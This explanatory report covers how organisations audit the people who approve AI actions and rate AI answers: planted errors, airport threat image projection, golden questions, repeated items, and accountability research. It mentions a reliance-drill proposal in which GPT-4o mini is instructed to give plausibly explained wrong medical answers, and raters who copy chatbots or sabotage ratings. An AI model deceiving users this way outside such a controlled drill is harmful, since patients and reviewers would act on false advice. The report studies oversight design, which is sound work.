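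An employer should therefore test its auditors on a sample with plenty of rejections and borderline items, and look at how many of one auditor's rejections the other shares. Such a sample also helps keep re-decisions blind, since an auditor who knows that 97% of the items were approved can guess the first verdict without seeing it. If both auditors approve everything, kappa is undefined, because observed and chance agreement are both 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. Even when kappa is defined, it can't show whether the auditors are right, because two people who share a misunderstanding will agree with each other.

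## Planting known errors to see whether approvers catch them

Auditors who review an item a second time can misjudge it, and they may disagree with each other. If they plant an error themselves, they already know the item should be rejected. They can also plant as many errors as they need, whereas a random sample contains only the few that occur in real work.

### How planting works

The auditor first creates an item with an error that could have come up in ordinary work, for instance by changing a date in a valid benefits claim so that the claimant no longer qualifies. The AI system's past mistakes are good models. The approver must be able to find the error from the information on the screen, because missing an error they couldn't have detected doesn't show carelessness.

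The auditor then randomly mixes the planted items with real ones at a set rate, such as 2%, and makes sure that approving a planted item does no harm. A planted command should never run, even if the user approves it, as in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. A planted claim should belong to an invented person whom the payment system cannot pay.

The catch rate is the number of planted errors the approver rejected divided by the number they saw. It helps to ask the approver what was wrong with each item they rejected, since someone who rejects at random will occasionally reject a planted error. As soon as the approver decides, the system tells them that the item was planted and points out the error if they missed it.

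Suppose 1% of real items are bad. If an auditor rechecks 1,000 random items, about ten will be bad. If the approver caught six of those, their true catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 85%. With 100 planted errors, the auditor can estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. A random sample would need about 10,000 items to contain as many bad ones.

Five planted errors are enough to identify someone who approves everything. An approver who catches 80% of errors has about a one-in-3,000 chance of missing five in a row. But the same approver has a 67% chance of missing at least one of the five, so a single miss is weak evidence that someone isn't checking.

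### Why people miss rare errors

People miss targets more often when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

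People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from harmless objects, or because they become more willing to answer "nothing there" when unsure. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "nothing there", but no consistent loss of ability to tell targets from harmless objects. The true shift may be smaller than the average it reports, because the smaller studies tended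 to report the most extreme effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When nearly every image is harmless, this feedback mostly confirms that "nothing there" was correct. An employer who tells approvers about every audit they pass to show them that someone is checking may therefore also teach them that errors are rare.

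Looking for a weapon in an X-ray is a different task from reading a claim or a command, so the effect may not be the same size for approvers. But if approvers respond in the same way, planting errors changes the catch rate it is supposed to measure. An auditor who plants many errors for a week and then stops will probably see approvers check better that week than during the rest of the year.

### Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

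Many airports plant errors with software called threat image projection. The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener decides whether someone should search the bag. The software records the decision and tells screeners when they find a projected threat. Airports typically do this to about 1–4% of bags.

The scores can be a useful measure of vigilance if each screener is tested with enough planted threats. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million planted threats and 728 screeners. To find out how much the scores depended on luck, Buser split each screener's results into two groups and compared them. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean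 that luck played no part. Buser considers this good enough for a first indication, but recommends at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory training.

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 planted threats under the formula that Buser used. Screeners at the airport saw twice that number every six months. An approver who handles 50 items a day, 2% of them planted, would need about eight months to see 170.

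Buser also compared the scores with 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners detected about 80% of these items, and those with better scores on planted threats were more likely to catch them. At least at this airport, then, the scores reflected screeners' ability to find real items, but they overstated it because the planted threats were easier to find.

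In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the same method. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) explains that officers whose monthly score falls below a target must take remedial training. In June 2006, 501 of the 830 officers at Orlando International Airport failed, according to AviationPros' *Orlando Airport Security Fails to Detect Dangerous Items* (2006). Those failures could mean that the officers were careless or the images were too hard. TSA officials told GAO that they may reassess frequently missed images in case the images are unrealistically difficult.

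The Department of Homeland Security ran undercover tests of the TSA's checkpoints in 2015. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that the TSA failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items. This doesn't prove that projecting pictures of threats onto X-ray screens was useless, because the undercover testers tested the equipment and procedures as well as the officers. Those pictures can't test whether an officer will find something hidden under a passenger's clothes. Similarly, planted errors can test how well an approver reads a request, but not whether some harmful actions bypass the approval step.

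Undercover tests can also overstate how well people perform. Local TSA staff had been running covert tests at their own airports, and in 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Officers did worse in the contractor's tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and one small airport told GAO that it struggled to find testers whom the officers wouldn't recognise.

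### Whether planting makes people more careful

The airport scores are much better evidence that planted threats measure screeners' vigilance than that they increase it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted threat image projection than at those that had not. But the airports that adopted it may also have had better equipment or training, and the claim is hard to check because performance data are secret. At the airport that Buser studied, scores on planted threats rose over the four years, but the screeners may just have learned to recognize the pictures.

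Laboratory experiments provide clearer evidence of cause and effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that raised detection was showing people short bursts of images in which targets were common and giving them feedback, but this also raised false alarms.

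Chen and Howe (2016) describe that experiment in more detail in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People examined 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained one. They then found the rare targets as reliably as the common ones. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a similar result among real screeners, who detected threats better during a set with many of them and still did better in the next set, where threats were rare. But Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen images, so an annual training day is unlikely to keep approvers alert.

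Becker and colleagues scattered planted targets among real ones, which is closer to what an auditor would do. Students searched 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays with a planted T and gave feedback on those, students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed at around 2% or less.

In a later experiment, students looked for two letters, one of which made up 80% of the planted letters. Planting raised detection of that letter from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be chance. An employer who plants only wrong payment amounts therefore shouldn't expect approvers to get much better at noticing forged documents.

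This improvement doesn't seem to depend on the fear of getting caught. Students who received no feedback could not tell which displays were planted, but they still got better at finding the letter that the researchers planted most often. Becker and colleagues conclude that people who encounter a target more often come to expect it and look for it. Feedback may still help with the less common targets, because it shows people the ones they missed.

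In the first of these experiments, one in six displays was planted. Few employers would want approvers to spend that much time on artificial items, and the experiments don't show whether planting 2% of items would have a similar effect.

### Rewarding a monitor whom nobody can check

Pay or penalties could give approvers a further reason to look. In 2012, Rahman showed that an employer can make honest checking a monitor's best choice by secretly planting cases and tying the monitor's pay to the answers, even if nobody else can verify the monitor's reports. Rahman's example is a restaurant owner, Ann, who secretly takes money from the till so that Bob has to count it.

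The same idea works for approvals if the employer pays a bonus *R* for every correct verdict on an item whose right answer it knows. Let *p* be the share of items that are planted errors and *g* the share that the employer has already confirmed as sound. The approver can't tell which items these are. Someone who approves everything loses the bonus on the planted errors, and someone who rejects everything loses it on the sound items. If checking an item costs the approver *c* and always reveals the right answer, checking is the best choice when

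*p* × *R* > *c* and *g* × *R* > *c*.

If checking costs 50 cents and each kind of known item makes up 2% of the items, the bonus has to exceed $25. With half as many known items, it has to exceed $50. In theory, the employer can therefore make planted errors as rare as it likes if the bonus is large enough.

The confirmed sound items are necessary because the AI system also makes errors that nobody planted. Ann can treat any mismatch reported on an ordinary night as false only if nobody else takes money from the till. An employer who treated every report of an unplanted error as false would punish approvers for catching real mistakes.

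### Proposals for people who oversee AI

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) that organisations secretly put mistakes into an AI system's advice and see whether users follow it. They define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the user would have solved better alone, so a drill should contain only mistakes the user could have caught. The AI system can produce these mistakes itself. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, when instructed to mislead the user, gave a wrong answer with a plausible explanation to a medical question it usually got right.

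They also imagine doctors who review AI-written emails to patients. About one email in a thousand would contain a small but important medical mistake, and the system would stop the doctor from sending anything during the drill. A doctor who reviews 20 emails a day would meet such a mistake about once every ten weeks. Within a year, that is often enough to identify a doctor who never reads the drafts. But it would take decades to collect 100 results, the number needed to compare airport screeners reliably, and drills this rare probably wouldn't change what doctors expect to find.

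Hunter and colleagues suggest letting doctors suspend drills in an emergency. Where misleading advice could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, they would run drills only in a separate training environment.

Their paper describes how to test the idea but reports no trial. At least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI help, or with AI help plus one or two drills followed by feedback. Comparing the last two groups would show whether drills make students reject bad advice or merely distrust all advice. One or two drills is far fewer than the 50 planted errors in the letter experiment, so a disappointing result would not rule out a benefit from planting errors regularly.

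The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, has also suggested testing human reviewers with deliberately misleading cases.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes planting faults in AI-written software to test its reviewers in two ways. The share of faults they find without AI help measures their competence, and the share they catch over time in their normal work measures their vigilance. A reviewer who finds 90% in the competence test but only 30% in normal work probably isn't looking closely or lacks the time. One who finds 30% in both needs training or better information, and the threat of an audit won't help much.

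Ghanem also suggests a way to check whether planted faults resemble real ones. The auditor divides the reviewer's miss rate on the AI system's own mistakes by their miss rate on independently planted faults. If a reviewer misses 50% of the AI system's mistakes but only 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5, and the planted faults understate how often the reviewer misses real mistakes. This could happen because AI mistakes tend to look plausible, or because the reviewer has absorbed the system's assumptions by reading its explanation first. Ghanem presents these ideas as hypotheses and doesn't test them on reviewers. An auditor would also have to find a good number of real AI mistakes to calculate the ratio, so planting faults can't completely replace judging real items again.

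### Recognisable plants, resentment and false alarms

Approvers may learn to recognise the planted items. At the airport Buser studied, 92 planted threats were enough for screeners' scores to reach a reliability of 0.7 in the first six months, but by the eighth six-month period, 205 were needed. Screeners were catching more of the planted threats by then, probably because they had become familiar with them, so the scores separated good screeners from weaker ones less well. Buser also cites a 2022 study that found a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, which could let a screener notice the editing without recognising the weapon.

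Buser recommends regularly replacing some of the pictures, for instance 10% a year. Approvers of claims or commands might recognize planted errors from more ordinary clues, such as an invented claimant with no earlier correspondence. Before using a set of planted errors, an auditor could mix them with real past errors and ask a few colleagues to pick out the fakes.

Approvers may also feel deceived. Hunter and colleagues worry that staff will become anxious if someone may trick them at any moment, and recommend explaining the purpose after each drill. An employer can announce in advance that it plants errors, without revealing when. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because nobody could realistically hide such a scheme from professional radiologists, and the participants still probably found more of the real targets than pairs working without plants. Becker and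 colleagues note that airport screeners have reported that projection makes their job more engaging. But screeners presumably expect tests as part of a security job, and office staff who don't expect them may react more like the students who brought their coins back late.

False alarms are a bigger problem when good and bad items look alike. Chen and Howe compared planting targets with the double reading used in breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two people examine each image and a third settles disagreements. In their version with planted targets, only one person examined each real image, which left time to examine planted images. The planted images raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%.

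When the targets looked like tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and people were no better overall at telling tumours from harmless spots. They had mainly become more willing to report a tumour. The experiment had only 13 or 14 initial observers under each arrangement, most of them students, so it can't be used to predict how radiologists would perform. But the contrast with the letter experiments makes sense, since a T is much easier to tell from an L than a malignant spot is from a benign one.

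When bad items are rare, even a modest rise in wrong rejections can outweigh the benefit of planting errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad, and planting errors raises the share of bad items caught from 50% to 80% but also raises the share of good items rejected from 3% to 9%. The approver then catches three more bad items and rejects about 59 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does at least about 20 times as much damage as a wrong rejection, which may be true of a command that deletes a company's records but probably isn't true of a routine email.

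## Checking the people who rate AI answers for training

Raters constantly have to tell good items from bad ones that look alike. A rater typically compares two AI answers to the same request and picks the better one. Often neither is plainly wrong, so a company checking the rater has no obvious right answer to compare the rater's choice with.

### How companies check raters

A company can test raters before they start paid work. When OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it tested how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers. Once the work starts, a company can mix in golden questions (rating tasks with a known answer), give the same task to several raters, have experts re-rate a sample, or check how long each task took.

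*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) is the best recent account of what happens to raters who fail these checks. It draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors. Some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. The reviewers look for signs that a rater has used AI, such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very quick work. They cannot use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They also cannot tell raters what made them suspicious, because that would help others avoid detection. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

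Immediate removal is a severe penalty, but one contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time". Many raters may think they won't be caught. The number of removals doesn't show how many offenders escape or how many honest raters the reviewers wrongly accuse. A rater who finishes quickly may be cheating, experienced or in a hurry. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the problems of US data workers.

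### Why disagreement is weak evidence of carelessness

Raters often disagree. In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. These figures come from work with much weaker models than today's, and they don't show how much of the disagreement was due to carelessness.

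Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, offer a simple model of the problem. A rater judges a share *q* of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Let *p* be the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and *s* the chance that an expert does. The chance that the rater and the expert agree is then

1/2 + 2*q*(*p* − 1/2)(*s* − 1/2).

Suppose the choice is fairly close, with *p* and *s* both 70%. A rater who judges every item carefully agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the items agrees 56.4% of the time, a difference an auditor could hardly notice. If the better answer is clearer and *p* and *s* are both 95%, the careful rater agrees 90.5% of the time and the other 82.4%.

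In many real comparisons, the two responses are close in quality. Liu and colleagues used four sets of preference data to estimate how many items an expert would have to re-judge to tell careful raters from less careful ones. In three of the sets, it took 100 to 500 items per rater, even under optimistic assumptions about what the expert knows. If a rater labels 1,000 items a week and the company wants a weekly verdict, an expert would have to redo 10% to 50% of the rater's work, so the company might do just as well to pay experts to do the rating.

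### Why more checking helps only slowly

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), by a partly overlapping team, models raters who know that their pay depends on the check. Each rater chooses how much effort to put in. The company can't observe this effort, so it estimates it from the rater's answers to *n* golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate reaches a pass mark. The rater weighs the chance of a bonus against the effort, and dislikes uncertain pay.

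If raters' effort were fixed, the risk of misjudging who deserved the bonus would fall exponentially with the number of test questions. For example, if 25 questions left a 10% risk, 100 questions would leave a risk of about 0.01%.

But raters can adjust their effort to the test. If the pass mark is 80%, a rater given 10 golden questions must be right about 95% of the time to have a 99% chance of passing. With 100 questions, 88% is enough, and with 1,000 questions, 83% is enough. Luck matters less on a longer test, so raters can safely do work only slightly better than the pass mark.

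The company can respond by moving the pass mark closer to the standard it wants. Then a rater who meets that standard will sometimes fail through bad luck, and the company must pay more to attract people who dislike that risk. Liu and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen pass mark, the company's loss compared with being able to observe effort directly shrinks in proportion to

1/√(*n* log *n*).

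They also show that no pass-mark scheme can guarantee a faster rate. Going from 100 golden questions to 1,000 cuts the loss by only about three-quarters.

Part of the problem is the pass mark, since a rater who is safely above it gains almost nothing by improving. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that if pay rises steadily with measured quality, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so ten times as much checking cuts it by 90%. The slower rate under a pass mark also depends on raters being able to reduce their effort a little at a time. If they could only choose between a few fixed levels of effort, the loss under a pass-mark bonus would shrink exponentially as checking increased.

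These formulas describe how the loss changes when the number of checks is large, and assume that raters understand the test and respond to it rationally. They don't predict how a tired rater will behave after two golden questions.

### What makes a good golden question

Liu and colleagues use the model to derive two criteria for golden questions. The correct answer must be certain, because when careful people split evenly on a question, a rater's answer doesn't show whether they judged or guessed. Golden questions also need the same format as the real tasks, and should come from the same mix of subjects, so that raters treat them like any other item.

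Liu and colleagues find such questions with a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. They select the comparisons on which the reward model is most confident, and human experts can then remove bad ones. In most of the six data sets tested, the most confident tenth of the predictions matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

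One drawback of choosing questions this way is that the most certain comparisons are usually the easiest, so a rater who guesses at everything difficult may still pass. The reward model may also have learned past raters' mistakes. If they favoured long answers, the "correct" answer to a golden question could be merely the longer one, even when the model's confidence is high.

Liu and colleagues tried golden questions on 90 raters recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each rater picked the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks, and raters who got both right received a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 raters, the checks were golden questions that looked like ordinary ones. The other 45 saw the same two questions, each with an added sentence identifying it as an attention check and giving the answer to select.

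The researchers then looked at accuracy on the other seven questions:

| Type of check | Raters who passed | Raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The golden questions separated careful from careless raters better, but the evidence is weak. The gaps differ by about four percentage points, which is less than a third of one question out of seven, and the paper reports no significance test. Some conscientious raters may also have failed the attention checks, because raters had been told to choose the safer answer, but at least one check required them to select an answer that explained how to humiliate a former partner online.

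The experiment doesn't show that checks made anyone more careful, because both groups could earn a bonus by passing and no group worked without checks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the golden questions had a stronger influence on behaviour, but their results show only that golden questions were better at identifying who was already doing good work. They cite a 2011 study by Harris in which rewards tied to golden questions improved workers' accuracy. A company could test whether checks make AI raters more careful by randomly assigning some raters to work without them and comparing everyone's accuracy on the ordinary questions.

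### Showing raters the same question twice

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes that the company show a rater some of the questions twice and count how often they make the same choice. This check requires neither an expert nor a known answer. A careful rater with unusual tastes should mostly make the same choice both times, even though they will disagree with other people.

Suppose careful raters answer repeated questions the same way 95% of the time, while someone flipping a coin does so half the time. A rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the questions and judges the rest carefully will then be consistent 86% of the time, 9 percentage points less than a rater who is always careful. For the close choices in the earlier example, the same two raters differed by only 1.6 percentage points in how often they agreed with an expert. Detecting that difference would take roughly 90 times as many questions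 as detecting the difference in consistency.

The paper's comparison is calculated from assumed rates of self-contradiction, so real raters might do worse. They may also remember their first answer, which would make a careless rater look consistent.

A bigger weakness is that some bad raters are consistent. Someone who always picks the longer answer, or reliably picks the worse one, will pass. Cox interviewed a contractor who had worked on several companies' models and admitted either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Repeated questions could expose the random choices, but the sabotage would only show up in a comparison with a known answer or with other people's judgement, so a company also needs some golden questions.

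### Raters who spot the test or copy an AI

Golden questions stop working if raters can identify them. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that raters can defeat them by colluding, and warn that the risk is greater when there are few golden questions. If each ordinary question goes to one rater but everyone gets the same golden questions, two raters who compare notes can assume that any question they have both seen is a test. Giving some ordinary questions to several raters makes this harder and provides overlapping labels.

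A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better may pass the golden questions without reading them, because questions with a certain answer are usually easy for an AI too. The reviewers in Cox's report can check written comments for wording that suggests a chatbot, but they can't do this when a rater only picks one of two answers.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether raters agree in ways that an AI's labels can't explain. The company first has an AI label the same questions. Suppose the AI prefers answer A on 100 of them, but careful people prefer B on 20 of those. Two careful raters who both notice the 20 exceptions will agree on every question. If the company compares one rater's choice on one question with the other's choice on a different question from the same 100, the choices will match only 68% of the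 time. The 32-point difference is evidence that both raters responded to something the AI missed. A rater who copies the AI always chooses A and matches a careful rater 80% of the time in both comparisons, so the difference is zero.

In a test on preference data, researchers simulated cheats by replacing some raters' labels with random, repetitive or AI-generated ones, and assumed the remaining raters were honest. When they picked one rater from each group at random, the honest rater scored higher about 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for older methods. Some of the raters assumed to be honest scored below the cheats' average, either because they were cheating too or because they had difficult questions. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a rater's work, but not to dismiss the rater.

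The method works best when the company and the cheat use the same AI model. It is designed to catch people who copy some or all of their answers from an AI. Someone who forms their own opinion and blends it with the AI's is harder to detect, and Zhang and colleagues think catching such strategies may require many trusted answers. The five AI models they used all date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model that misses fewer of the exceptions would leave less human judgement to detect.

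Companies can also cause raters to copy an AI themselves, by showing them its suggestions. In an experiment with 410 people, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that such suggestions didn't make participants faster, but did make them more confident and pulled their labels strongly towards the AI's. Models scored much better against these labels than against labels people had produced unaided. A company that tested its model against such labels could mistake its raters' deference for an improvement in the model.

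### Paying raters to agree with each other

Trusted answers are expensive, so a company might prefer to reward raters for agreeing with one another, but raters can agree without doing the work. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade each other's essays. If everyone grades by length or formatting, the grades will match perfectly but be a poor measure of the essays' quality.

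When raters share a clue that takes little effort to spot, such as an answer's length, adding peer comparison to expert checks does not reduce the number of expert checks needed. Gao and colleagues prove this for a wide range of peer-comparison methods.

Suppose judging an item carefully costs a rater 10 cents' worth of effort, and the company pays the rater $1 when an expert checks the item and agrees. Careful raters match the expert 90% of the time, while raters who pick the longer answer match half the time. If the company pays a fixed amount for unchecked items, careful judging is worth the effort once the expert checks more than 25% of items.

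Now suppose the company pays raters $1 for agreeing with another rater on an unchecked item. Raters who all pick the longer answer always agree, whereas careful raters agree only about 82% of the time because each makes occasional mistakes. The expert must check more than 48% of the items before raters would all be better off working carefully. But a rater who starts working carefully alone would agree with the others only half the time, so no rater gains by changing first unless the expert checks more than 67%.

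Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that this result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues fix the size of the rewards and pay for each task separately, but a company could raise the rewards or pay raters by rank. They also assume that all lazy raters see the same clue. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, where lazy raters had no shared clue, ranking raters by how well they agreed with their peers and paying them by rank could motivate them about as well as expert checks on half the tasks.

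This is a good defence of peer comparison for some kinds of work, but probably not for rating AI answers. Xu and colleagues point out that it is much easier to judge how authoritative an answer sounds than whether it is true. Raters could coordinate on that, on the answer's length, or on a popular chatbot's opinion. Zhang and colleagues' method can discount the chatbot's opinion, but raters could still coordinate on the other two. A company that uses peer comparison for AI ratings therefore still needs some expert checks or golden questions.

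### What careless ratings do to the model

*How Humans Help LLMs* cites research from 2023 and earlier that found noise rates above 20% in many preference data sets, though some of this noise is presumably honest disagreement. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which models trained on noisier preferences did worse at summarising and dialogue.

The damage from careless raters depends on whether they choose at random or consistently favour one kind of answer. Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, padded one. If 30% of all ratings are coin flips, the short answer still wins 57% of the time (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%). The reward model learns the right preference but underestimates its strength, and more data can help offset the noise. If the same 30% of ratings always favour the longer answer, the short one wins only 42% of the time. The reward model then learns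 to score padded answers higher, and more ratings of the same kind will reinforce the error.

Developers who train on these ratings may get a model that pads its answers or sounds confident when it is wrong. They can seldom trace such a fault to particular raters, because they pool many people's ratings and often add AI-generated data. The problem is much easier to fix before training. Unlike an agent's user who has approved a harmful command, a company that discovers a careless rater in time can discard all of that person's ratings, including those nobody checked.

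## What to do with audit findings: feedback, pay and penalties

Discarding a careless rater's labels protects the model, but it doesn't make anyone more careful. Audits make approvers more careful only if the approvers care what the auditor finds. An employer can make them explain their decisions, pay them for good ones or penalise them for bad ones, but each of these can backfire.

### Making people answer for following a machine

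Psychologists call people accountable when they expect to explain their decisions to someone. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in a simulated flying task. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on experiments with the same simulation, shows how strong the bias was without accountability. Half of the 80 students had an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. When the aid did not flag six events, these students missed 2.4 of them on average, compared with 0.2 among students who had no aid. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, the students using it followed about four.

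In the 2000 experiment, people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

In a flight simulator, by contrast, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Professional pilots presumably already feel answerable for a flight, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, or checking everything may have made pilots feel more accountable.

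Later experiments with automated aids are small and give mixed results. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountable students showed no such difference. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, told half of 40 participants that they would be interviewed after a computer game played with an automated partner. The players' and the partner's scores differed significantly between the groups, but their combined score did not. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long such effects last.

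Telling people that they are responsible seems to do less than making them explain themselves. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those told about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. Putting "you are responsible for this decision" on the approval screen may therefore achieve little. Audit findings can supply the more useful warning, because they show which mistakes the system makes.

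Some of the automation bias in laboratory studies may arise because participants have no reason to check. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting this bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Experts doing something close to their real job showed much weaker bias or none. This is encouraging for employers, but experts also know more, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to motivation.

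### When accountability makes people think

Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to someone they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, sets out such conditions.

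In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some answered anonymously, and others expected to defend their views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose opinions they didn't know. Half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half did so afterwards.

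People who knew their listener's political views shifted their own stated views towards them. Those who didn't know the listener's views, and had not yet taken a position, thought about the issues in more complex and self-critical ways. People who had already taken a position mostly used their thinking to defend it, especially if they were accountable.

An approver who hears about an audit only after approving an item is in this last situation. The audit can't have made them more careful over that item, and they are likely to respond by defending their decision. This is an inference, because all the accountable participants in the experiment knew before taking a position that they would have to defend it. An employer should therefore announce in advance that it audits approvals, but choose which items to audit after they have been approved. A surprise audit can still measure how people normally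 work. The auditor might get a more honest discussion afterwards by showing the approver the item again without their earlier verdict and asking what they would decide now.

A written standard is compatible with the condition that approvers shouldn't know the auditor's views if it explains what counts as an error without letting them guess the verdict on a particular item. If approvers know that the auditor dislikes large payments, they can reject large payments without reading them. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) reports a similar effect in a simulated meeting of advertising professionals, where accountability sometimes led participants to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

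### Answering for the result or for the method

Many researchers have preferred to hold people accountable for how they decide rather than for the results, because good decisions can turn out badly and pressure over results can make people defensive. Most of the experiments behind this view lasted a single session. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues ran a ten-month experiment, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017).

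More than a thousand people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. They could answer up to 137 questions and update their forecasts as events unfolded. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their results, their method, both or neither. Those accountable for their method had to follow guidelines for good forecasting, such as looking at how often similar events had happened before. Those accountable for their results received the same guidelines but were judged only on accuracy.

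Chang and colleagues found that forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Those accountable for their results were more accurate than those accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters accountable for their method gave explanations that were more useful to other people and improved those people's own accuracy. Forecasters accountable for both made better forecasts than those accountable for method alone, and gave more useful explanations than those accountable for results alone. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that different guidelines might have changed the comparison.

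Forecasters can learn from their results because they regularly find out they were wrong. Approvers get much less of this feedback when errors are rare. Suppose an approver handles 10,000 items in ten months, 1% of them bad, and the employer audits 5%. Even if the auditor recognises every error, someone who approves everything without looking will hear of roughly five wrong approvals, and someone who catches 80% of bad items will hear of roughly one, which is too few for either to learn much by trial and error.

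When errors are rare, an auditor probably has to judge the approver's method on real items, despite the forecasting finding. Planted errors can restore some of the advantage of judging results. If 2% of items are planted errors, the same approver sees about one a day and finds out immediately whether they caught it. The experiment supports judging both method and results, though it didn't involve planted errors or people who had stopped looking.

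Judging people by their methods and judging them by their results are both open to abuse. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that judging methods can become a bureaucratic ritual in which people spend their effort looking rigorous. When managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, they changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Approvers who can choose their own items could similarly lower their error rate by taking the easy ones.

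### Paying people to think for themselves

An employer can also pay people for using their own judgement. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the observation that ordinary pay for correct answers can make it rational to follow a worse adviser. Let *m* be the chance that the AI is right and *h* the chance that the person would be right after working on the problem. If the work costs *c*, a right answer earns *R* and a wrong one loses *L*, a self-interested person accepts the AI's answer whenever

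*m* ≥ *h* − *c* ÷ (*R* + *L*).

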